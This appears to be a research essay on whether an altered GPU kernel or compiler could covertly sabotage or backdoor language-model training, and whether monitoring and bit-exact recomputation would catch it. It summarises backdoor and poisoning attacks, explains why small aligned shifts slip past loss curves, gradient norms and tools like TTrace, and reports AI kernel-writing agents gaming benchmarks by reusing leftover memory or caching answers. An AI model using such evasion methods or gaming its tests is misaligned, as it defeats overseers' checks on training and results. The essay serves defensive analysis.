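The flash attention failure shows that one-sided rounding errors can accidentally ruin a training run. Deliberate attempts to ruin one have mostly been cruder. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) considers a model whose layers are split across computers owned by different people. One dishonest participant flips the sign of everything they pass forward, or sends back random noise instead of gradients.

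In a more common arrangement, many machines, called workers, each train a copy of the whole model on their own share of the data, and a server averages their weights after every round. The workers' weights differ slightly because their data differ. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) tested the effect of every worker shifting every weight by a fixed multiple of the normal spread between workers.

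| Shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on ten kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

The attacker did not need to know what any weight did. This test resembles a tampered kernel in that an altered library would also affect every machine. But the shifts were much larger than rounding errors. For a number about one standard deviation in size, a shift of half a standard deviation is more than 100 times the largest error from rounding to BF16.

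Gentler interference does less harm. In one small test in *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) hid the same half of the rows in every batch from an image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) placed trusted checkers between the machines that held different layers of a model, to compare each message with a running average of earlier ones. Across more than 75 simulated attacks, the checkers tended to catch the ones that raised the loss most, and the attacks they missed did little damage.

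That result is less reassuring about a tampered library. The method starts its running average while all the workers are honest, and it assumes that most workers at each stage stay honest. If every machine ran the same altered kernel from the first step, the average would already include the error. A competitor could plausibly waste part of a rival's computing budget this way, if the harm were no larger than the usual difference between runs with different seeds.

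### Tilting a general tendency

Yuan and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a corrupted operation can bias a model. They altered dropout, an operation that sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In their version, the values were chosen deliberately. It still dropped the expected share and left the others correct, so its outputs met all the visible requirements of dropout.

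In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on pictures with 100 possible labels and attacked a single label. The model then applied that label too often, and the label's precision, the share of pictures given it that belonged to it, fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy did not fall, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed the change. The same kind of bias toward one label could make a spam filter accept spam without making it reject ordinary messages.

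QuRA works similarly, choosing between two permitted roundings for each weight. But dropout lets an attacker change values by much more. PyTorch's version zeroes half the values by default, whereas rounding to BF16 changes a number by at most 0.4%. The attack on precision also needed the correct label of each picture. Yuan and colleagues expect a rogue employee or a dishonest cloud provider to have the labels, but say that someone who controls only the dropout code might not. A version that needed no labels dropped the largest values and left the whole model about as accurate as guessing.

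An error applied regardless of the training data may still change a model's tendencies. For instance, a kernel that discarded the smallest gradients, as one AMD chip does with some tiny numbers, might weaken whatever the model learns from rare examples. But the attacker would have little control over which tendencies changed or in which direction. Such a change also affects ordinary inputs, so anyone who measures the right tendency can see it, although a new model has no known correct value for comparison.

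### A backdoor from the loss code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the code that computes the loss. The attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. During training, the code copies some examples, adds the backdoor's trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label. It then computes a second loss on the copies and combines it with the normal one, so the model learns both its normal task and the attacker's.

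A model trained from scratch on everyday photographs applied the label "hen" 99% of the time when an image contained a certain nine-pixel pattern. Its accuracy on normal photographs was 65.3% with or without the backdoor. Another model judged whether film reviews were positive. After the attack, it rated 98% of reviews that mentioned a certain director as positive, up from 53%, while its normal accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. A third model counted the faces in a picture. With one pixel switched off, it instead identified four particular people, with 62% accuracy.

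This attacker knew less than an insider would, but the attack code had access to much more than a matrix kernel does. It received the inputs, the labels and the model, and it could run the model on new examples. The attacker changed the loss, and every kernel computed the gradient of that loss correctly, so there were no numerical errors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed comparing the list of operations in each training step with a signed copy, because their attack adds operations. That comparison would miss a change inside a kernel, which leaves the list the same.

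Two later experiments did use wrong arithmetic. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) interfered with an activation function while a network learned to read handwritten digits. Whenever the network processed one chosen digit, the attacker forced some of the function's outputs to zero, and the network came to associate those zeros with that digit. Afterwards, the attacker could construct pictures that produced the same zeros, and the network gave them the chosen label in 60% to 100% of cases. Breier and colleagues had physical interference in mind, such as lasers or voltage changes, but they note that software could do the same.

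*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to fine-tuning three larger image networks, with success rates of 88.9% to 98.3%. Retraining with examples of the doctored pictures cut the rate to roughly 5%. These experiments show that miscalculation during training can plant a backdoor even when the data and the training script are clean. But an output forced to zero is wrong by 100%, and the attacker has to know which class the network is processing. In *DeepBaR*, the attacker also has the weights and the code.

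### Changes inside the normal spread

Baruch and colleagues came closer to testing how large the changes need to be. In their main experiments, 12 of 51 workers were dishonest. These workers estimated the normal spread of each weight from their own honest results, then trained a backdoor into the model while keeping every weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of a picture.

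The server could take a plain average or use one of three rules meant to resist dishonest workers. The trimmed mean averages only the values nearest the middle for each weight. Krum uses the weights of the single worker whose weights are closest to those of its neighbours, and Bulyan combines the two methods.

| Server's rule | Backdoor success: digits | Backdoor success: objects | Normal accuracy: digits | Normal accuracy: objects |
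|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

The rules designed for security did worse than the plain average, because they can select the dishonest workers' weights and discard honest ones. Averaging diluted the attack among 39 honest workers, but it was not a dependable defence. When the attackers used shifts of up to one standard deviation on the digits, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging too, and normal accuracy was 95.6%.

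An altered kernel on every machine would avoid this dilution, but Baruch and colleagues' attacker was far better placed in other ways. The dishonest workers had the model, labelled data and time to retrain the backdoor after each round, and they could send any weights they liked. Their changes were small compared with the differences between workers, but 0.2 standard deviations is still about 50 times the largest BF16 rounding error for a number the size of one standard deviation.

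Such shifts can build up over time, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) that no rule that ignores earlier rounds can fully prevent the harm. They proposed averaging each worker's updates over many rounds, which shrinks the honest noise and makes a steady push stand out. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes an attack on this defence, in which the attacker keeps the changes aligned from round to round but at right angles to the normal update. Defences that look for workers who differ from the rest need honest workers for comparison, and a tampered library installed on every worker would leave none.

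### A billion small shifts

Limiting the error in each number only weakly limits the errors' combined effect. Suppose a gradient contains D numbers, each with independent random noise of standard deviation s from one batch to the next. An attacker shifts each number up or down by δs, where δ is a small fraction, in a chosen pattern. The pattern defines a direction in which the weights could move.

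To measure the gradient along that direction, multiply each number by +1/√D or −1/√D, following the pattern, and add up the results. The noise mostly cancels. Its variance in the sum is D × s²/D, or s², so its standard deviation is still only s. The shifts all add up with the same sign and come to D × δs/√D, or δs√D. Therefore

shift ÷ noise = δ√D

With a billion numbers, √D is about 31,600. If δ is one ten-thousandth, the shift is about 3.2 times the noise.

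| Numbers in the gradient | Shift along the chosen direction, with δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 times the noise |
| 100 million | 1 time |
| 1 billion | 3.2 times |
| 100 billion | 32 times |

Nobody could detect a change of this size from one number in one batch. The overall size of the gradient would not reveal it either, because the combined noise in all directions is 10,000 times larger than the shift.

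The number format matters a lot. Rounding a number once to BF16 can change it by up to 0.4%. If an attacker could push each of a billion numbers by that much, the total would be more than 100 times the noise. In FP32, the same calculation gives a total of about a five-hundredth of the noise, so a steady push would take roughly 280,000 steps to overtake it, even if training never corrected the push.

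The same square root appears in research on dishonest workers. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) explains that when a server limits each number separately, the total error an attacker can cause grows with √D. Stronger methods avoid this in theory by examining all directions together. But the best known exact methods need computing time that grows with the cube of D, so practical versions split the gradient into pieces. Choudhary and colleagues attacked each piece and, with control of a fifth of the inputs, reduced the accuracy of several models from over 80% to below 10%.

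*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves a related result for linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model. Honest examples pull the weights in nearly unrelated directions, while an attacker can make all the poisoned examples pull the same way. Each poisoned example can therefore have about √D times the influence of an honest one, where D is the number of weights. If about 1% of the examples are poisoned and the model has more than about 1.7 million weights, the attacker can choose almost any set of weights and make it a point where training would stop, despite two standard defences. The proof assumes that the attacker can design the poisoned examples freely and the honest ones spread evenly in all directions.

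In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested how small the changes to a finished model could be while still adding a backdoor. They trained backdoors into small text classifiers while capping the change to each weight. With a cap of 0.01, the trigger word produced the chosen answer 92% to 100% of the time. With a cap of 0.001, the rate was 52% to 59%, barely better than guessing between two answers. In the simpler of the two network types, the changes under the 0.01 cap came to about 0.5% of the overall size of the weights, only slightly more than the largest BF16 rounding error. They suggest that rounding errors could hide such changes.

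An error in a gradient takes much longer to have that effect, because the optimiser scales it down before it reaches the weights. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.0001, a steady shift in the gradient of 0.01% of the noise moves a weight by about 0.00000001 per step, so the weight would need a million steps to move by 0.01. With a shift of 0.4% of the noise, it would need 25,000 steps. Very large models might need smaller changes in each weight, but Garg and colleagues did not test models of that size.

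### Finding a direction that matters

All of this assumes that the attacker knows which way to push each weight. If the kernel chose the signs at random, the typical shift along a useful direction would be δs. With the right signs, the shift is larger by the square root of the number of weights, or about 31,600 times for a billion weights.

The useful direction depends on the current values of the weights, so it changes as the model learns. It also differs between runs, because a new model starts from random weights, and a part of the network that comes to recognise program code in one run may do something else in the next. A pattern of signs worked out for one run would probably be useless in a run with a different seed, and out of date after a while even in the original run. Storing one sign for each of a billion weights would also take 125 megabytes.

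The successful attacks avoided this by recalculating the backdoor during training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code computed a new backdoor gradient from the current model, and Baruch and colleagues' malicious workers retrained the backdoor in every round. A matrix kernel has no obvious way to do either.

Fine-tuning gives the attacker a better chance, because the starting weights may be public. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, into four parts. The attacker held only the second part, and saw the numbers that passed through it but no text. The attacker had first trained a private copy of the model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger word, changing only the layers in the second part. While the participants fine-tuned the shared model on conversations about finance, the attacker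 added those changes to it a little at a time.

The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. Its loss on ordinary financial conversations was almost normal. After further safety training, it still answered more than 60% of these harmful requests. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, the safety training removed the backdoor.

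This is the closest published case to a kernel's position in the middle of a network, and it shows that an attacker doesn't need to see any text. But the attacker could write directly to the weights, didn't have to keep the changes as small as rounding errors, and knew both the starting model and which layers the part contained. A matrix kernel looks unlikely to plant a specific backdoor in a model trained from scratch, though this is easier to imagine when someone fine-tunes a well-known public model.

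### What information reaches a kernel

A kernel that computes dW = XᵀG receives the matrices X and G and their dimensions. It doesn't receive the name of the model, the layer or the purpose of the run, so calls from two layers of the same shape look alike. In the middle layers of a language model, the words have become long lists of numbers that mix information from many positions in the text.

A kernel that handled a model's last layer could receive the correct labels in numerical form, because with the usual loss for classification, the gradient at the model's output is negative only at the correct label. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (2020) describes training in which several parties hold different facts about the same people and only one has the labels. The others can sometimes work out the labels from the gradients they receive. The kernel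 would still have no description of what the labels meant, and most kernels in a large model work much further from the output.

Speed is another constraint. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack needed extra forward and backward passes, which took more time and memory. They reduced this overhead by attacking only near the end of training or only in some batches. A kernel that did much extra work would be slower than the alternatives, so an autotuner that times the candidates would tend to choose another one. Always rounding one way might take almost no extra time, but working out which way would favour a chosen behaviour could take a lot.

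The alteration would also have to survive changes that its maker could not foresee. Laboratories change their model size, batch size, library versions and how they divide work among chips. A compiler may fuse the multiplication with neighbouring operations, so that the altered kernel never runs. The makers of fast16 needed separate rules for each build of their target programs. Like the maker of an altered kernel, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker could not test the code on the real run, but that code adjusted itself by measuring gradients for the whole model, which a kernel that performs a single multiplication cannot do.

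### An insider who knows the run

A kernel attack is more plausible if the attacker works at the laboratory. Whoever builds the cluster's software image may know the model's design, the data and how the work is divided among the chips. With access to saved copies of the weights, that person could work out a useful direction in which to change them, and update it as training went on. The kernel would then only have to apply a change calculated elsewhere.

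But an insider with that much access could more simply alter the training data, the loss code or the saved weights. The main reason to choose a kernel would be concealment. Yuan and colleagues make a similar argument about dropout. They think an employee who changes the training script is more likely to be caught than one who replaces a low-level routine, and that odd results are easier to explain away when they come from an operation that is supposed to be random. Odd results from a kernel could similarly be blamed on rounding. This advantage matters most where colleagues check the script and data closely but use the libraries without checking them. Repeated updates would weaken it by creating more files and activity for someone to notice.

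A compiler maker would need less inside help. Since a graph compiler also handles the loss, an altered one could in principle add operations like those in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack. It would not need to hide the backdoor in rounding errors, though the added operations would still take time to run.

An outside attacker might also obtain inside information, as fast16's makers seem to have done. But their task was much simpler, because they had to lower a few known physical quantities using a formula that did not change while the simulation ran.

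## Would ordinary engineering tests notice an altered kernel?

Engineers test kernels before using them, monitor training runs and evaluate the finished models. These checks are meant to find mistakes, but an altered kernel would also have to pass them to go unnoticed.

| Check | What engineers compare | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | A kernel's output with the expected result on a few inputs | Large errors on ordinary inputs | Errors within the tolerance; rare triggers |
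| Gradient check | The backward pass with measured changes in the loss | A wrong formula or a missing term | Errors in number formats that the check doesn't use |
| Loss curve | The loss with its usual course | Errors that soon harm learning | Slow drift; hidden behaviour that leaves the loss alone |
| Gradient norm | The overall size of the gradient with recent steps | Sudden growth or collapse | Small shifts in a constant direction |
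| Final evaluation | The model's scores with those of earlier models | A general loss of ability | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the questions |

The conference slides *Making Pytorch Training Regressions visible in Practice* describe unit tests as fast and frequently run, but the least realistic. Tests that resemble real training are the slowest and may not finish in time to keep a bad change out of the shared code.

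### Testing one kernel

A unit test usually fills some matrices with random numbers, runs the kernel and compares its output with a reference computation. KernelBench, a popular set of 250 tasks for AI systems that write kernels, tests each kernel on five random inputs of the same shape (Sarkar, 2026, *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*).

One of Sarkar's examples shows how testing at a single shape can miss a fault. A softmax kernel turns a row of scores into shares that add up to 1. The kernel works on blocks whose width is a power of two, so it pads shorter rows. The padding should be minus infinity, which gets a share of zero, but the faulty version used zeros. Three scores of 0 should get a third each, but with one zero as padding they get a quarter each. A row of 256 scores needs no padding, so the kernel handles it correctly. The fault showed up in none of ten tests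 at regular sizes and in six of ten at awkward ones.

Sarkar planted nine such mistakes, and all nine kernels passed a test with one fixed shape. All nine failed when Sarkar varied the shapes and compared the results with an FP64 calculation on a CPU, while 15 correct kernels passed. The first test must have been very loose, though, because one of the mistakes doubled every result of a common activation function, an error that would have failed a test at PyTorch's default tolerance.

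The choice of reference matters even more for tampering. KernelBench treats PyTorch's result as the right answer, and on an NVIDIA chip PyTorch usually gets its matrix products from cuBLAS. If someone had altered cuBLAS, the test would compare new kernels against the altered result. Sarkar's FP64 reference avoids this because it doesn't use the GPU's libraries.

Gradients need a separate test, and engineers can do this by changing a weight slightly and measuring the change in the loss. In the earlier layer with inputs (1, 2), weights (3, 4) and a desired output of 10, the true gradient for the second weight is 2, but a faulty kernel returns 1.9. Raising that weight by 0.001 raises the output from 11 to 11.002 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.502002. Dividing the change in the loss by 0.001 gives 2.002, so 1.9 is clearly wrong. In BF16, however, 11.002 rounds to 11 and the check gives zero. Engineers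 therefore need a more precise format, for which the library may run a different kernel from the one used in training.

### Why random inputs seldom meet a trigger

If a trigger occurs in a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, five random tests will miss it 99.9995% of the time, and 10,000 will miss it 99% of the time. Tests may miss it even more often in practice, because random numbers don't resemble the data inside a real model. The flash attention failure, for instance, depended on ties for the highest attention score, which random inputs rarely produce.

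Faulty chips provide evidence on a large scale. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that sometimes gave wrong results without warning. In the company's experience, artificial stress tests missed more than 60% of such chips. Many of the faults depended on the data, so a chip could pass a general test and still fail on a particular training job. Engineers had to replay the job that triggered the alert, using the same model and data, to find these faults.

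Software faults can be just as selective. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 bugs that made torch.compile produce wrong results without an error message. In one, a small model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler reused an outdated version of the calculation. A test that called the model four times or fewer would have missed the bug. Five specialised testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the paper's benchmark.

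Li and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite existing tests so that they contained patterns known to cause problems. This exposed 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. AI can also search the compiler's source. Lebar (2026), an engineer who has worked on XLA and Triton, spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon running AI agents over LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler components. The agents reported hundreds of plausible bugs that years of ordinary testing had evidently missed, including many that would make LLVM generate wrong code.

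Triggers based on size are easier to rule out than triggers based on values. A training run uses a limited list of matrix sizes, so engineers can test every one, but they can't test every set of numbers the matrices might hold. Testing random sizes is less reliable, since 100 of them would have had only about a 5% chance of triggering the cuBLAS fault that cut some long sums short.

### Signals from the training run

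Three accidental faults show how differently errors can appear in the loss. The most obvious was a torch.compile bug that stopped OLMo, an open language model, from learning properly. Li and colleagues use this case to show how serious such bugs can be.

Another fault was in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for splitting the training of large models across many GPUs. Each GPU held part of the table that turns tokens into vectors, and a mistake made the software pick the wrong vectors, which led to wrong outputs and gradients. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with the fault and another without it. The two loss curves took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. An engineer without the correct run for comparison might have taken longer to notice the fault.

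The loss showed no sign of a bug that affected the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the bug, which was in the training library DeepSpeed. Several GPUs each held a full copy of some layers, and DeepSpeed was supposed to clip those layers' gradients, which means shrinking unusually large ones. It did so on the first GPU only, so the copies gradually drifted apart. BLOOM's developers noticed after ten days, while looking into another error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, combining the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.7%.

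Engineers also watch the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradient entries. A few huge values raise it, but many tiny shifts barely change it, even if an attacker has aligned them all in one direction.

Evaluations of the finished model are also noisy. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point loss of ability would be hard to detect. More questions would reduce that noise, but they would not reveal a backdoor unless one of them contained the trigger.

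Engineers who notice a symptom may still misdiagnose it. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs when the cause was a defective chip. If a tampered library caused an odd loss curve, engineers could similarly respond by replacing chips or changing the learning rate.

### The XLA fault at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, a fault in the XLA compiler affected some of Anthropic's Claude models while they were answering users. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes it as one of three overlapping problems that lowered the quality of answers.

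A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate code then picks one of the more likely tokens. Anthropic's models calculated these probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's processors work in FP32, and XLA is allowed by default to use the extra precision to save time. As a result, two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely, and sometimes the most likely token was excluded from the selection. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.

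In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. A fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic withdrew the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, about ten days after releasing it. On 12 September, the company reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the problem had also reached Claude Opus 3, and it withdrew the code there the same day.

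User complaints revealed the problem. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the other two problems caused different symptoms on different machines. The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled.

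InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". A unit test that compared the approximate search with an exact one, at the batch sizes in use, might well have caught the fault. But a test of the search alone could have missed it, because the surrounding operations affected whether the fault appeared. Anthropic switched to the exact search, moved more of the calculation to FP32 and began running more sensitive evaluations on the systems that serve users.

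This fault was accidental, and it stayed in use for days at a company with strong reasons to look for it, even though it produced text that customers read and complained about. Nobody reads gradients that way, so a similar fault in a backward pass could last much longer.

### Tools that look inside a training step

Loss and accuracy are too coarse to reveal many errors, so researchers have built tools that check intermediate steps. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a 2026 talk by Jiang and Huang, describes current monitoring as still dependent on noisy signals that engineers sample only occasionally, which suggests that most laboratories have not yet adopted such tools.

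*Training with Confidence* introduces TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from training programs known to work. It records what those programs do, looks for relations that always hold, and works out when each one applies. One such rule is that when several GPUs hold full copies of the same weights, the copies must stay identical. The BLOOM bug broke that rule long before anyone noticed a problem.

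TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real-world training errors within one training step, and it also found six new bugs. In a wider collection of 88 silent errors, 32% came from the user's own code, 32% from the framework, 12% from mathematical operations, 12% from hardware and 8% from compilers. Kernels and compilers therefore cause some accidental errors, but fewer than user code or frameworks do, so a tool that detects most errors overall may detect a smaller share of those in kernels and compilers.

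TTrace runs one training step of a distributed program and of a simpler single-GPU version, using the same starting weights and data, and compares the outputs and gradients of every layer. To decide how much difference to allow, it runs the simpler version again with its inputs changed by about one rounding error and measures how much each layer's results change. It reports any layer where the two programs differ by much more than that. It can then give each layer the same fresh inputs in both programs to find where the error starts.

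This method found the Megatron-LM fault in 54 seconds. In all, TTrace detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in NVIDIA's training software. Ten of the 14 produced wrong gradients. One of the new bugs gave wrong attention gradients when the software split long texts across GPUs. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) followed with *TrainVerify*, which checks distributed training programs by verifying equivalence.

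Both tools would have much more trouble detecting an altered kernel library. If every GPU ran the same altered kernel, copies of the weights would stay identical and TrainCheck's rule would hold. TTrace's two programs would call the same library, so the same error could appear in both and cancel out in the comparison. The bugs that TTrace measured in detail caused errors about 100 times larger than BF16 rounding error. An alteration the size of a rounding error would fall below TTrace's threshold even if only one program contained it.

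An engineer would be more likely to notice an altered kernel by running TTrace's simple version with an independent library. This would expose a large error in cuBLAS on the data tested, but it would still miss a small one.

### Kernels written by AI

AI agents increasingly write GPU kernels, and they do so faster than experts can check them, according to *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these kernels are in production use. The agents try many versions and keep whatever passes the test and runs fast, which has exposed many weaknesses in the tests.

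The best-known case involves Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose AI CUDA Engineer uses language models to write and improve kernels. One flaw in KernelBench was the way it reused memory. The test computed the correct answer, then released the memory that held it. The new kernel could receive the same block for its own output, with the correct answer still inside. *Kevin* (2025) points out that a kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) links this flaw to a Sakana kernel for multiplying triangular matrices.

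*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Sakana itself, describes kernels that passed KernelBench and appeared 50 to 120 times faster than the original because they skipped work or relied on the particular test inputs. When the researchers removed the flawed tasks, their system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. The paper cites an earlier finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that about 40 of the tasks had problems. Some had outputs so small that rounding errors could dominate them, and others had outputs that barely changed when the inputs did.

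Other groups have counted these tricks. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 generated kernels did their work where the test's timer could not measure it. Some others returned answers saved from earlier inputs, and a few passed because those answers were within the test's error tolerance. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick, used in 259 of them, was to calculate in a less precise format, such as FP16 instead of FP32, and convert the result back. Another 67 saved the correct result during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run.

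Benchmark developers have responded with tougher tests. Lange and colleagues' version varies the inputs and starting values and also tests backward passes, which earlier benchmarks had left out. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) calls for tests on shapes that the kernel's developer has not seen. *AutoKernel* (2026) tries eight to ten input configurations in three number formats, adds extreme values and awkward sizes such as 1,023, and requires three runs to produce identical bits. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into a complete AI framework and measures the accuracy of the whole model.

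Stricter tests find many more faults. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) re-examined 2,638 AI-written kernels that another system had already accepted. They found that 39.5% had errors that would fail at any tolerance. Most of these kernels had replaced an infinity or an invalid number with an ordinary one, which can hide a problem because infinities and invalid numbers are often a warning sign that training has gone wrong. Without that category, the figure falls to 8.7%. Their 12 checks include one for gradients, but the kernels in the audit had no backward pass to test.

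Tests can miss some faults even when the inputs are well chosen. Zhang and colleagues examined ten production kernels from popular open-source software for running language models and found a data race in one. In a data race, one thread may overwrite a number before another has finished using it. The threads may run in a safe order on the chip engineers use for testing and in a harmful order elsewhere.

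The errors in these AI-written kernels fall between accident and sabotage. No one asked the models to cheat, but the search rewarded kernels for passing the test, so the errors that survived were ones the test could not detect. Ordinary bugs are not selected this way, so their detection rates probably overstate the chance of catching a deliberate change. An attacker could run the same public tests on an altered kernel and revise it until it passed. Hidden test inputs and a reference that the attacker can't alter make this harder, but hidden random inputs help very little against a kernel that behaves correctly until a rare trigger occurs.

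## Can a training step be recomputed bit for bit elsewhere?

Engineers who repeat a training step somewhere else can catch even small errors from an altered kernel by requiring every bit to match instead of allowing a tolerance. In the earlier example, an attacker shifts each number in the gradient by a ten-thousandth of its normal noise. Ordinary tolerances would accept that shift, but in FP32 it moves a typical number by about a thousand rounding steps, and an exact comparison fails if a single number is off by one step. The two sides can compare hashes instead of exchanging the numbers themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint of all the weights that changes if any bit changes.

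Cankaya measured how much a comparison looser than bit for bit can hide. When an H100 repeated work that an A100 had done, the results differed even with identical settings. Changing the batch size as well made the difference 1.08 times as large, and changing the number of GPUs that shared the work made it 0.9 times as large, so an auditor could not have noticed either change. An auditor could have noticed only bigger changes, such as a different implementation of attention, which made the difference 10.5 times as large.

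An exact comparison also fails on harmless differences, so the auditor has to reproduce the original conditions in detail.

### What has to be recorded

If no kernel uses atomic additions, an auditor can reproduce a finished model's output from its exact weights and the settings that Cankaya held fixed. To reproduce a training step, the auditor also needs a record of the data, the optimiser and several random choices.

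| What to record | Why the bits depend on it |
|---|---|
| GPU model | Tensor cores of different generations drop different bits. In Cankaya's tests the H100 and H200 agreed with each other but not with the A100. |
| Weights and optimiser state before the step | The update starts from both. |
| Data and its order | They decide which examples share a batch and in what order a kernel adds up their gradients. |
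| Random seeds | They control dropout and any random rounding. |
| Software versions, including the driver | A new version may choose or compile kernels differently. |
| Autotuner choices | Timings can favour a different kernel the next day. |
| Parallel layout | It determines how the chips split long sums. |
| Batch size on each GPU | The library picks its kernel partly by matrix size. |

Most of these items stay the same throughout a run and take up little space. The weights and optimiser state are much larger, so laboratories save them only at intervals, as checkpoints. An auditor can load a checkpoint, repeat the steps up to the next one, and compare hashes.

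### Rounding away the differences between chips

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made three different NVIDIA GPUs (an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti) produce identical models. Their method computes each layer in 64-bit floating point (FP64) and rounds the result to 32-bit (FP32). Differences between the GPUs usually affect only the last digits of the FP64 result, and the rounding removes them.

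Rounding to FP32 can fail to make two GPUs agree when a result lies almost halfway between two FP32 numbers. For example, suppose results were rounded to whole numbers, and one GPU computed 2.4999 while another computed 2.5001. The first would round to 2 and the second to 3, and the two runs would diverge from there. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded. The auditor, who repeats the run on another GPU, sees from the log that the trainer rounded down and changes the 3 to a 2.

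The trainer writes "ignore" whenever a result is close to a number that the format can hold, because the auditor must not copy the rounding direction in those cases. If the trainer's GPU computes 1.9999 and the auditor's computes 2.0001, both round to 2, but the first rounds up and the second rounds down.

With this log, the GPUs produced identical results throughout the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 25 values per step for the classifier and 21 for GPT-2, out of millions in the log. PyTorch's random number routine sometimes gave different results for long inputs even with the same seed, so Srivastava and colleagues wrote their own version of dropout.

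Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed GPT-2 log was about 20 megabytes per step, with only 512 tokens in each step. The log grows with the number of tokens, so a step with 524,288 tokens, as in the flash attention experiments, would need about 20 gigabytes. FP64 is also poorly suited to large models because modern AI chips are built to do most of their arithmetic in much shorter formats. The same idea could work with FP32 calculations rounded to BF16, but the experiments did not include this.

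Besides exposing errors, this method removes some of them. If an altered kernel changed only the last digits of an FP64 result, rounding to FP32 would normally erase the change before it reached the next layer.

### Could a dishonest trainer misuse the log?

The auditor changes some results according to the log, so a dishonest trainer might use the log to get a manipulated model accepted. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use. This trainer can round each near-halfway result in either direction, so n such results give up to 2ⁿ different models for the trainer to choose from.

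They argue that this would not let the trainer plant a chosen backdoor, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings. The models also differ less from one another than models trained on the same data in a different order. The argument seems right for this attack. To compare the finished models, the trainer would have to train each one, which is much like trying several seeds and keeping the best result. But if the client had fixed the seed in advance to prevent such selection, the trainer could use the log to regain some freedom to select.

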